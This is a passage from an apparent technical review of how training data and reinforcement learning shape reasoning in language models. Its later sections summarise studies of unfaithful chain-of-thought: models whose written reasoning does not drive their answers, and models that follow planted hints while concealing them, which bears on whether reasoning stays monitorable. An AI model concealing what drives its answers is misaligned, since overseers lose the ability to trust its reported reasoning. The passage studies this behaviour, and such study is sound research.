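Developers can also leave documents as they are and mix in questions with worked answers. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the largest scale, pretraining four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One model was trained only on a general collection of web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, reasoning data made up 20% of the mix.

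The researchers used two sets of reasoning data. The first had 1.2 million carefully chosen traces averaging more than 10,000 tokens. The second was much larger and more varied, but its answers averaged only about 550 tokens and were of uneven quality. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned all four models on the long traces. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so the two columns are not comparable.

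| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Long traces | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Short, varied answers | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Short answers helped far more than long traces, but the two sets differ in variety and repetition as well as length, so the result doesn't show that short working is better to learn from. The long traces contain roughly 12 billion tokens and would have to be repeated about 16 times to fill a fifth of a trillion-token mix. The short answers contain 336 billion tokens and needed no repetition. Akter and colleagues attribute the short answers' advantage to variety and scale.

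Adding the long traces to the short answers made no difference at first but raised the score by 4.3 points after fine-tuning. The researchers call this a latent effect of high-quality data. But the fine-tuning used the same long traces, so the score may have risen simply because this model had already seen them.

They also tested whether a model pretrained without reasoning data could catch up through more fine-tuning. Doubling its fine-tuning data raised its score to 34.0%, still below the weakest of the three models pretrained with reasoning data. They conclude that fine-tuning can't replace reasoning data in pretraining. But those three models were pretrained on about 200 billion tokens of such data, and the extra fine-tuning added perhaps a quarter of that. A fair test of early against late reasoning data would give both models the same total amount.

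The advantage lasted through reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult high school mathematics competition, the model pretrained on both kinds of data scored 45.2% and the model pretrained on neither scored 12.3%.

In fine-tuning, keeping only answers longer than 4,096 tokens, about 2% of the short, varied set, raised a model's mathematics score from 28.4% to 61.0% but lowered its score for following instructions from 57.6% to 39.9%. The long answers were also more often about mathematics (75%, compared with 56% of the full set), so length is only part of the explanation. The study reports accuracy but not how much the models wrote, so its results don't show whether early reasoning data makes a model's own reasoning longer.

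### Why Llama filled its limit with repetition

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, did measure length, and they found that it can be a badly misleading sign of reasoning. They applied the same reinforcement learning to the base models Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, the pair that Gandhi and colleagues had compared on number puzzles. Qwen's correct responses grew steadily longer and contained coherent reasoning. Llama's responses quickly lengthened to the 4,096-token limit, but they typically began with a boxed final answer and then just repeated themselves. Llama's accuracy barely improved, and on GSM8K it fell.

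Llama had skipped the reasoning and then failed to stop writing, so its token count made it appear to reason at great length. The researchers suspected that pretraining was the cause, so they gave Llama 20 billion tokens of midtraining on different texts and repeated the reinforcement learning.

One collection of mathematical web pages, FineMath-4plus, made little difference. Llama still began with a boxed answer, then repeated "Solution" until it reached the limit. Two other collections, MegaMath-Web-Pro and a larger version of it, led to much higher scores. The researchers credit the quality of the text, but that quality comes partly from rewriting. They had a Llama chat model clean up the pages in the larger version, with instructions modeled on those for the original MegaMath-Web-Pro. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a chat model's orderly way of setting out mathematics.

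The researchers next replaced a tenth of the web text with questions and answers. After reinforcement learning, answers with short working brought no improvement over web text alone. Long traces from DeepSeek-R1 improved accuracy considerably but made training unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and sharp increases in response length. Models trained on these traces had a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 4,096, which gave them more room for both reasoning and repetition.

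The question-and-answer format therefore did little by itself. But the short answers came from web pages, while the long traces covered problems closer to those in the tests. The source of the questions made a large difference in later experiments, so the weak result for short answers may be due more to their subject matter than their length.

**Instructions and responses.** Adding a further 1% of ordinary chat data improved the short-working mix. After about 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the model trained with chat data pulled ahead of the one trained without it, and its responses lengthened more smoothly. The same addition temporarily raised the long-trace model's scores but didn't prevent its later decline.

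The researchers had to change the reinforcement learning to stabilize the long-trace model. Prompting the model to think before answering slowed the growth in response length, but accuracy still declined late in training. Raising the response length limit in stages worked better. With a limit of 2,048 tokens for the first 200 steps, 4,096 until step 320 and 8,192 until step 400, responses grew gradually and scores kept improving.

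For the final models, the researchers trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, and then on about 20 billion more in three separate branches. Questions and answers made up 30% of the text in each branch. They had long traces in one branch, short working in another and a mixture of both in the third. The other 70% of the text was the same in all three.

At 3 billion parameters, the short branch did better before reinforcement learning. It scored 31.4% on MATH-500, compared with 25.8% for the long branch, which was midtrained on long traces, and 7.4% for the original Llama. After reinforcement learning, the long branch wrote the longest responses and did best, about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. At 1 billion parameters, the long branch again wrote the longest responses but did slightly worse than the other branches.

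### Responses that never reach an answer

Llama's repetition is an extreme case of output truncation. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding Reasoning Potential in Foundation Model by Learning Diverse Chains of Thought*, measured how often responses reached their token limit after different kinds of midtraining. Their base model had 85 billion parameters, of which it used about 6 billion for each token. They compared three datasets:

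- **KnowEdu** is a general collection of educational text, rich in knowledge. One model trained on 30 billion tokens of it and nothing else.
- **LongCoTPool** consists of long reasoning traces, mostly on mathematics and largely by DeepSeek-R1. The researchers had removed traces that were cut off or had no answer.
- **CoTP** is a selection from LongCoTPool. The researchers chose traces that resembled a small reference set in the kinds of steps they took and in how predictable their words were.

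For the last two, the mix was one-third traces and two-thirds KnowEdu. All the models then had the same fine-tuning on 60,000 long traces, followed by 300 steps of reinforcement learning (RL) with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table gives the range of truncation rates across four sets of competition problems, and the average accuracy on those sets plus MATH-500.

| Midtraining data | Truncated before RL | Truncated after RL | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL |
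|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowEdu only | 81–86% | 45–49% | 10.5% | 9.4% |
| With LongCoTPool | 71–83% | 1–3% | 31.1% | 43.6% |
| With CoTP | 57–75% | 4–6% | 37.5% | 51.4% |

The model midtrained on educational text wrote at length and often failed to finish, although one might expect it to reason too briefly. Fine-tuning had evidently taught all three models to start long chains of thought but not to end them. The fine-tuning limit of 16,384 tokens may have contributed. If it cut off the ends of longer traces, it would have had the same effect that Muennighoff and colleagues observed in *s1*.

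The long traces alone didn't prevent truncation either. Before reinforcement learning, the LongCoTPool model's truncation rate on the BeyondAIME problems was 82.7%, slightly above the KnowEdu model's 80.8%. The large difference appeared only after reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that the KnowEdu model, which solved only about 1% of the AIME problems, produced too few correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

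Truncation is also a poor measure of how good the reasoning is. After reinforcement learning, the CoTP model had its outputs truncated more often than the LongCoTPool model on all four sets, but it was also more accurate on all four.

Zhang and colleagues tried other midtraining data with the same fine-tuning, which allows a rough comparison by genre. Average accuracy was 12.1% after midtraining on questions and answers without chains of thought, 11.8% to 18.1% after three sets with short working, and 31.1% to 37.5% after the sets with long traces. This seems to be strong evidence for long traces, although the models midtrained on them had an advantage because the fine-tuning used long traces too.

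### How early and how much

Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, propose that this kind of practice is the main benefit of midtraining. They pretrained small models (70 million to 1 billion parameters) on 128 billion tokens of web text and added different specialized texts partway through. Midtraining helped most when its text was closer to the fine-tuning data than web text was. For the largest model, adding mathematics lowered the average loss on word problems after fine-tuning from 0.942 to 0.851, which means the model gave the correct next token about 10% more probability on average. Adding general instructions instead did not change the loss.

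The best share of specialized text depended on when it was introduced. The researchers varied the share of code from 10% to 80% and introduced it after 12 billion to 105 billion tokens of training. A share of 80% gave the best results on code when introduced early but did much worse than 10% when introduced late.

Mixing code with web text also worked better than switching to code alone. By a rough calculation, the model that switched was trained on about twice as much code, 45 billion tokens against 23 billion. However, it started on code after 83 billion tokens, compared with 12.6 billion for the other model, so the late start may explain part of the difference. All of this may not apply to reasoning traces in large models, because the timing experiments used the two smallest models and measured how well they predicted code, not how they reasoned.

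Large developers tend to add reasoning late and in small amounts. Ettinger and colleagues list nine sources of synthetic "thinking" text in the midtraining mix for Olmo 3. The average lengths in the table are for each full source, not just the part included in the mix.

| Source | Tokens in the mix | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ traces | 1.87 billion | 10,900 |
| General reasoning mix | 1.87 billion | 3,700 |
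| Llama Nemotron traces | 1.25 billion | 5,300 |
| OpenThoughts2 traces | 1.25 billion | 5,000 |
| Rewritten mathematics traces | 0.85 billion | 2,900 |
| Reasoning about code methods | 0.46 billion | 1,400 |
| Reasoning about mathematics methods | 0.38 billion | 1,100 |
| Gemini traces | 0.25 billion | 4,500 |
| Problems a program can check | 0.16 billion | 1,100 |

Together these sources supply 8.3 billion tokens, or 0.14% of the tokens the largest model had been trained on by the end of midtraining. That was still enough for the word "Okay" to trigger long reasoning in Olmo 3. Akter and colleagues used more than 20 times as much. The Olmo team could also have used far more, since it took only 6% of the 20.9 billion tokens in the Llama Nemotron source.

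Other developers have begun to reuse the mix. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes three versions of midtraining based on it. One version used all the available text from three of the thinking sources, which raised the share of thinking text from about 8% to about 10%. The developers averaged the weights of the three resulting models, and the combined model did better than any of them. The versions also differed in their science and mathematics text, so even a direct comparison between them would not isolate the effect of the extra thinking text.

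## What reinforcement learning does with habits learned from text

Reinforcement learning, usually the last stage of a reasoning model's training, typically rewards correct final answers, however the model reaches them. It could erase habits learned from earlier text if another way of answering earned more reward. But the model learns from its own responses, so its habits also determine which responses can be rewarded.

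### A puzzle with short and long solutions

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied this with a puzzle simple enough to analyze mathematically. The model gets a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and must give their product. This is called a parity problem, because the answer depends only on whether the number of −1s is odd or even. For the list −1, 1, −1, −1, the training text might contain either of two solutions:

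- **Short:** −1.
- **Long:** −1, −1, 1, −1. (Each number is the product of the list up to that point.)

Each step of the long solution multiplies only two numbers, while the short solution computes the answer from the whole list at once. Changing any one number flips the answer, so a model that has learned only part of the pattern does no better than guessing. Researchers believe that the number of examples a neural network needs to learn the short solution grows exponentially with the length of the list.

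In one experiment, small transformers were trained from scratch on lists of 50 numbers. When 75% of the solutions were long, the model soon solved every puzzle by writing out the steps. When 25% were long, it was still guessing after nearly 13 million examples, at least when it always chose the most likely next token.

The model had learned the long solutions, though. When the researchers sampled from its probabilities instead, it wrote a long solution about 25% of the time, and those solutions were correct. The other 75% of its answers were short guesses, half of them right, for a total accuracy of 62.5%.

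The most likely response was short because every long solution starts by repeating the first number on the list, and half of the short answers happen to equal that number. In the 25% mixture, long solutions make up 25% of all solutions, and short answers equal to the first number make up 37.5%. After writing that number, the model therefore gives stopping a probability of 37.5/62.5, or 60%. Continuing becomes more likely than stopping only when long solutions exceed one-third of the text, which is about the share at which the transformers started to succeed.

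### How reward makes long solutions common

Under reinforcement learning, the 25% model's accuracy rose from chance to 100% within a few rounds, and its typical response grew from 1 step to 50.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that long solutions are always right and short ones are right half the time. In each round, the model writes 1,000 responses, and the developer keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. If 10% of the responses are long at first, the developer keeps all 100 long ones and 450 of the 900 short ones. Long solutions now make up 100/550, or 18%, of what the model imitates. In general, a share *p* becomes

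p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p),

which doubles the odds of a long solution in every round.

| Rounds completed | Odds of a long solution | Share of long solutions | Accuracy when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% | 59% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% | 65% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% | 74% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% | 82% |

The share passes one-third in the third round, and from then on a model that always chooses the most likely token solves every puzzle. Responses got longer because the long ones were more often right, even though the developer never rewarded length.

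The example is an idealized version of STaR, one of three algorithms that Tsilivis and colleagues tested. They prove the same formula, with a small error term, for a simplified linear model. In their proof, a response earns a reward only if every step is correct, while the example checks only the final answer. Both rules give the same rewards here because the long solutions contain no mistakes. Many of the experiments instead used GRPO, which compares several responses to the same problem and also makes the worse ones less likely, so the odds need not double each round. The example also assumes that the model reproduces exactly the mix it trains on and never gets better at short answers.

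In principle, even a shallow transformer can compute parity without writing any steps. The trained models needed the steps only because they had learned the long method instead of the short one. This need came from the training text rather than the architecture, as it did with facts that never appear in the same document.

The researchers found a similar pattern with real text. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school math problems and kept the written working in only 5% of the examples. Under reinforcement learning, the model's responses grew longer, and it quickly matched the accuracy of a model fine-tuned with working in every example. It then kept improving, with solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning set, which the researchers suspect came from pretraining. Longer responses alone would not have been good evidence of reasoning, since Llama's responses in *OctoThinker* also grew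 longer under reinforcement learning but were mostly repetitive.

### When the text has no long solutions

If the pretraining text contains no long solutions, the model starts with zero probability of writing one, and reinforcement learning can't raise it because it multiplies existing probabilities. Training reinforces whichever guesses happen to be right, so the model continues to guess.

Reinforcement learning can favor long solutions only after the model has written some. In theory, they can start out very rare and still become common. If one solution in a million were long, the share would pass one-third after 19 rounds. But the STaR experiments drew 3,200 responses per round, so a one-in-a-million solution would turn up in about one round out of 300. The model also needs to see enough long solutions during pretraining to learn the method. When 5% of the solutions were long, reinforcement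 learning was unreliable after 20,000 steps of pretraining and succeeded more often after 50,000.

A web-scale collection will contain long solutions to many kinds of problems, but it may lack a particular method. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested this with an invented arithmetic in which symbols stand for numbers. Problems asked either for the result of applying several operations to a given number or for the starting number that led to a given result. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one to work forward through the operations, one to work backward from the end, and one to work in a randomly chosen direction. All three scored about 80% on problems with up to five operations.

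During reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only model leveled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. The model that started with both methods reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited which problem. Neither of the other two began using the method it lacked. These were short training runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so a larger model or a longer run might develop the missing method.

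### One format crowds out the others

Pretraining text usually offers several ways to write out a solution. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained models from scratch on mathematical text and known amounts of three sets of solved problems:

- **TinyGSM:** solutions written as short Python functions, with little explanation beyond a copy of the question.
- **OpenMathInstruct1:** solutions that put code between special tags.
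- **OpenMathInstruct2:** step-by-step solutions in natural language.

The formats are easy to tell apart, so the researchers could count how often a model used each one. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to grade-school math problems.

A model with 150 million parameters, pretrained on all three sets, switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's Python functions during its first pass through the problems, which was also when its accuracy rose fastest. A model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on the same mixture, converged on natural language, even though that had been its least common format and its Python answers had been more accurate at the start. The researchers suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in natural language. A developer therefore can't tell from the pretraining text alone which format a model will end up using.

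The other formats nearly disappeared. The smaller model also became slightly less likely to solve a problem at least once in 64 tries, even though its single-try accuracy rose. A stronger penalty for departing from the pretrained model preserved some natural-language solutions and prevented the decline over 64 tries, and single-try accuracy was about the same as with the weaker penalty.

Models usually converged on the most accurate format, but not always. One small model, pretrained on four passes through OpenMathInstruct1, at first used that dataset's format for 62% of answers and TinyGSM's for 28%, but still converged on TinyGSM's. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM's format was still more accurate, yet the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1's format and the model's accuracy fell. The parity example can't explain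 this result, because under its rule the more accurate kind of solution always becomes more common.

Zhao and colleagues also tried Expert Iteration, which, as in the parity example, trains the model to imitate only correct answers. Over three rounds, it moved the model only modestly toward one format. The researchers think this is because they restarted from the original pretrained model each round.

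A model can keep more than one way of reasoning through reinforcement learning. The two-method model that Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained kept both methods, even when 90% of its problems favored working forward. The problems in the *Echo Chamber* training were all of one kind, so a single format could work best on all of them. A model trained on more varied tasks might keep more of the variety in its pretraining text.

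### Changes in the first two tokens

Wang and colleagues, who traced the effect of the opening "Okay" to Olmo 3's training text, also trained the base model for 300 steps with reinforcement learning on competition math. They then compared the next-token probabilities of the original and trained models, given the same preceding text. The probabilities differed most at the first two tokens and only slightly after that.

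Reinforcement learning raised the probability of opening with a blank line and "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65. When the original model continued from openings the trained model had written, it was about as accurate as the trained model. In Qwen3-14B, reinforcement learning raised the probability of that model's best cue, "Alright,", from 0.04 to 0.58. Training mainly made both models more likely to begin the kind of text in which they already reasoned well.

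These runs were short and used one set of problems, and longer training might change more. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a 2026 study of a model's internal features, also examined short training and found that reinforcement learning strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, formatting and breaks between steps. It weakened features for the people, objects and units in a problem. Some of the measured improvement came from the model putting answers where the grading program could find them.

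### More pretraining, larger gains

The text a model was trained on earlier also affects how much it gains from reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this using chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning traces made of possible continuations, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles.

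The better a model had learned to predict human games, the higher it scored after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.99, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. Versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model, pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, followed the same pattern.

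For a fixed model size, it was best to use nearly all of a small computing budget for pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model.

These comparisons vary the amount of text and the size of the model, but not the length or genre of the documents. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, came closer to varying genre. They added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to a 1-billion-parameter model's 50 billion tokens of pretraining text. This increased the model's later gains from reinforcement learning on competition problems much more than quadrupling its size did. The added text came from Olmo 3's midtraining mix, which includes reasoning traces, so the benefit could come from the subject matter, more written-out reasoning, or more training.

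### Selecting habits or adding abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning only selects among things a model can already do. The usual test compares a model's results on one try with its results over many. If training only makes existing good answers more likely, the model should improve on a single try but solve no more problems than before when it gets many. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that base models matched or beat their trained versions when both had enough tries, and cites this as evidence for selection. The slight drop in performance over 64 tries in *Echo Chamber* fits this view.

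Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found that applying reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models improved accuracy on grade-school problems, both on one try and over 32 tries. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, single-try accuracy rose from about 2% to 18%, although some runs at that stage did not improve. Reinforcement learning lowered accuracy over many tries only when they had first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions. They conclude that fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning itself, narrows the range of solutions a model tries.

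*Echo Chamber* seems to contradict this, since its models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But their pretraining text included millions of solved problems much like the test questions, which may have had the same narrowing effect as fine-tuning.

Success within 32 tries is also weak evidence of a new ability. If a model uses a correct method once in 1,000 tries, there is only about a 3% chance that the method will appear in 32. If reinforcement learning then makes the method common, the model will seem to have gained an ability it already had. Similarly, the parity models wrote long solutions in a minority of their responses at first, and reinforcement learning made long solutions their normal response.

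The chess experiment gives more detail because Shen and colleagues could follow individual moves. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. A move with a 4% probability still comes up about once in 25 tries, so selection among moves the model could already produce may explain many of these improvements. After training, the written reasoning included more alternatives at each point but did not extend further ahead, and the models still had difficulty with continuations of more than five moves.

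*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, which argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve some problems that the base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling.

A model might also build new methods by combining operations it already knows. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) controlled which operations small models learned and how many examples of combined operations they were trained on. Models trained on more of these examples generally gained more from reinforcement learning. However, a model that had learned only one operation in isolation did not improve, even after 100 examples of combinations. Reinforcement learning may therefore produce solutions that no training text contains, but the model seems to need to know most of the operations beforehand.

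The case that reinforcement learning selects among habits already learned from text is strongest for format and for whether a model starts to reason in writing at all. These are the habits most likely to come from the length and genre of pretraining text. The evidence on problem-solving ability is mixed, and much of it comes from models far smaller than those developers deploy.

### Reasoning that no longer matches the answer

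A model can be rewarded for a correct answer even if its written reasoning didn't lead to it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes this point in its title. Another chess experiment suggests that the text a model trained on earlier can affect whether its written reasoning stays connected to its answers.

In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on different chess data. One dataset paired each position with only the best move, while the other gave the best sequence of four to six moves, counting both players' moves, and how much it would improve the position. Both copies were also trained on smaller amounts of other chess data and general instructions. After reinforcement learning, the two models played about equally well.

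The model trained on single moves, however, often chose a good move that had little to do with the reasoning it had just written, while the reasoning of the model trained on sequences mostly agreed with its moves. Longer responses did not explain the single-move model's improvement. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that this model had learned to find good moves internally but not to explain them, so it may have been rationalizing a move it had already chosen.

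This is some of the most direct evidence that training on bare results can lead to unfaithful reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. But the researchers used the text in fine-tuning, not pretraining, and tested only one base model. They also measured faithfulness by using another language model to check whether the reasoning agreed with the final move, and reasoning can agree with a move without having influenced the choice.

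The sequences contained no prose, so a model may not need explanations in words to learn reasoning that agrees with its answers. Another dataset described a search through possible moves in full sentences, but training on it made the model worse at chess. A program had assembled the sentences from stock phrases. When the researchers trained a smaller model on each dataset, it learned to predict 71% of the tokens in these descriptions with near certainty, compared with 24% for the move sequences. It had mostly memorized the phrases, and only the moves and evaluations between them remained hard to predict.

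## Whether the written steps produce the answer

In the chess experiment, a judge could see that a model's reasoning disagreed with its move. But even when the two agree, the reasoning may have played no part in the choice. To find out, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Arithmetic suits this test because every written step implies exactly one answer, and researchers who generate the training text can control how often its steps are wrong.

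### Calculations with errors in them

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers from scratch on two million short calculations. Each one has a prompt, an intermediate step and an answer:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The answer is 96 rather than −1 because the arithmetic is modulo 97. The numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so one less than 0 is 96.

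The researchers put random errors into a chosen share of the prompts and a chosen share of the steps, but always kept the original answer.

| Training text | Error | Answer implied by the prompt | Answer implied by the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96 | None | 96 | 96 |
| 5 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96 | In the prompt | 26 | 96 |
| 2 × 9 − 19 → 40 − 19 → 96 | In the step | 96 | 21 |

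A model can predict the last number in two ways. In stepwise reasoning, it calculates the answer from the written step alone. In skip-step reasoning, it calculates the answer from the prompt and ignores the step, although it still writes one. (This differs from the skipped steps in the social media experiment, where the model left steps out of its text.)

Both methods give 96 when the calculation has no errors. To distinguish them, the researchers let the model write its step and then replaced the first number in it with a random one. If 18 − 19 becomes 50 − 19, a stepwise model answers 31, while a skip-step model still answers 96. The share of answers that stay the same is close to 0 for stepwise reasoning and close to 1 for skip-step reasoning.

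### A threshold for errors in the steps

The researchers trained separate models on data with errors in 1% to 50% of the prompts and 0.1% to 90% of the steps. For each rate of prompt errors, they found a threshold for step errors. Below it, the models reasoned step by step, and replacing the step almost always changed the answer. Above it, two measures of unfaithfulness rose sharply: the share of answers that stayed the same after the step was replaced, and the share of wrong steps that the model followed with a right answer. With errors in 1% of the prompts, the threshold was between 1% and 10%.

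It makes sense that models abandon unreliable steps. If 1% of prompts and 10% of steps contain errors, a model can be right 99% of the time by using the prompt, but only 90% of the time by using the step. When exactly one of them is wrong, it is the step 11 times as often as the prompt.

The reason the other models kept using the steps is less obvious. In text without errors, the prompt predicts the answer as well as the steps do, and just below the threshold it predicts the answer slightly better. Wang and colleagues attribute the models' continued use of the steps to a preference for simple rules, since getting the answer takes one operation from the step and two from the prompt.

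They tested this explanation in two ways. First, they reversed the text so that the simple expression came first and the harder one served as the "step". The model still calculated its answer from the simple expression, so position did not explain the preference. It ignored the written step, which was now harder to use than the prompt, even though the text contained no errors.

Another experiment made it harder to compute the answer directly by using prompts with three operations, such as (a + b) × c − d, while the written step still left only one operation to do. With these prompts, models tolerated more errors in the steps before they switched to skip-step reasoning. This experiment also used a smaller modulus, 29, which may account for some of the difference. But both experiments suggest that a written step is more likely to produce the answer if it saves a lot of computation.

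### More accurate and less faithful

A model's way of reasoning can also change during training. With errors in 1% of prompts and 10% of steps, the model first learned the format, then reasoned stepwise and reached about 90% accuracy. It eventually switched to skip-step reasoning, in which the written step no longer affected the answer, and reached about 99%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen the improvement but not the change in reasoning.

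Between these phases, the model used both the prompt and the step. When they implied the same answer, it gave that answer, and when they didn't, it spread its prediction almost evenly over all 97 numbers. Wang and colleagues describe this as implicit self-verification. With errors in 10% of prompts and 10% of steps, the model stayed in this phase until the end of training. Replacing the step would change many answers in this phase too, so a changed answer shows that the step affects the answer but not that the model calculated the answer from it.

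The researchers warn that long training on written reasoning may reduce faithfulness. In their experiments, this depended on the training text. When 10% of prompts but only 1% of steps contained errors, the model kept reasoning stepwise. The timing of the changes also varied between training sets that differed only in their random numbers, and sometimes the final way of reasoning did too. A model with five layers instead of three switched to skip-step reasoning sooner, but the intermediate phase became visible again when the researchers used a larger modulus.

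Another experiment is less convincing. It used problems such as (a − b) × c, modulo 38, and separately examined those where c was 0, 2 or 19, because these values make some answers easy to guess. The researchers conclude that such shortcuts make models less faithful, partly because replacing the intermediate step had less effect on these problems. But anything times 0 is 0, and anything times 19, modulo 38, is either 0 or 19. Even a model that always calculated its answer from the written step would therefore give the same answer after about half of the replacements on these problems.

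### Unfaithfulness that disappears with training

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, found the opposite order, with unfaithfulness appearing early in training and then fading. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented entities and on questions that combined those facts. In one task, the model had to identify the tallest of several people. The training text always listed their heights correctly before giving the answer. The test questions were about entities that had appeared in the individual facts but never in a combined question.

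The researchers define the unfaithfulness gap as the share of right answers minus the share of responses in which both the answer and the reasoning are right. If 70% of answers are right but only 50% of responses get both right, the gap is 20 percentage points. The gap they measured was close to zero at first, widened as the model began to get answers right, and closed late in training.

The gap was larger and lasted longer when the questions involved more entities. Raising the ratio of combined questions to individual facts made the models learn faster but widened the gap in the comparison task.

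Pengmei and colleagues interpret the gap as a shortcut that models find before they learn to follow the reasoning. Their measure can't establish this, because a wrong list of heights can still lead to the right answer. If the true heights are 65, 72 and 68 and the model writes 64, 72 and 68, it will still correctly choose the second person by using what it wrote. In the sorting task, the researchers gave partial credit for answers but no credit for a full response unless all of it was correct, which would widen the gap even if the model used its reasoning faithfully.

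Wang and colleagues warn that long training may lead a model to ignore its steps, while Pengmei and colleagues recommend it because it makes the steps and the answer consistent. Their advice seems to conflict, probably because the steps in the second study contained no errors, so ignoring them had no benefit.

### How far this applies to ordinary text

The errors in the arithmetic experiment were unusual because they never affected the answer. When people make a mistake in their working, they usually carry it through to the answer. A solver who wrote 40 − 19 by mistake would probably answer 21, and a model could predict that answer only by using the mistaken step. Text with errors that carry through to the answer should encourage stepwise reasoning.

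The harmful errors are those where the working is wrong but the final answer is right. In ordinary text, such an error could come from a scanned textbook with a garbled digit in an equation, or from a student who gets the working wrong and copies the answer from the back of the book. It could also come from a flawed reasoning trace that a developer kept because its final answer was correct. No known study has measured how common such errors are in pretraining text or whether large models have a similar threshold. Wang and colleagues caution against applying their findings beyond the artificial task without much more testing.

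There is better evidence that large models use written steps when answering directly is too hard. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) tested 25 open models. The models had to track four letters in four boxes through up to 24 swaps and write out the contents of every box after each swap. Xin then replaced one of these lists with a different arrangement and let the model continue. The table shows how often Qwen3 models continued from the altered list and gave the answer it implied.

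| Parameters | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16% | 18% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 85% |
| 4 billion | 93% | 91% |
| 8 billion | 93% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 97% | 100% |

Without written steps, even the largest models did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps. When they wrote steps, the larger models nearly always relied on them. The low figures for small models partly reflect mistakes in tracking the boxes, but reliance still increased with size when Xin counted only problems that the model had tracked correctly before the replacement.

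At 4 billion parameters and above, base models relied on their written steps about as much as post-trained models did. They had evidently learned to do so for this task before post-training. But the prompt included three worked examples in the required format, so the result doesn't show that the models would have written the steps without them.

Xin also tested versions of OLMo 2, an earlier family from the Allen Institute for AI, saved at different points in pretraining. Nearly all of them were too weak at the task to show how reliance develops during pretraining. After 2.9 trillion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model tracked the boxes correctly up to the replacement in 3% of problems. The final version did so in 20%, but it had also gone through midtraining on text rich in mathematics, so the improvement could come from that text or from more training.

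The difficulty of answering without written steps also seems to matter in hint tests. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave 11 models hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Simple hints stated the answer, while complex ones required a calculation. For example, numbering the letters from A = 0, (X + D) modulo 4 is (23 + 3) modulo 4, or 2, which stands for option C.

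All 11 models followed simple hints more often than chance would predict, and many of their responses didn't acknowledge the hint. With complex hints, most models followed the hint without acknowledging it only about as often as chance would predict. They may have been unable to do the calculation without writing it out, or some may have been able to but tended not to follow hints that required it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

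### Four stages of one model

Dhoot and colleagues also used simple hints to see at which stage of training concealment arises. They tested the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. They chose 100 multiple-choice questions that all four versions could usually answer and sampled 20 responses per question from each version. The prompt included a block of metadata containing a wrong answer. When a version chose that answer, they used another model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

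| Version of Olmo 3 | Responses that followed the hint | Share of those that concealed it | Concealed cases that still mentioned the metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
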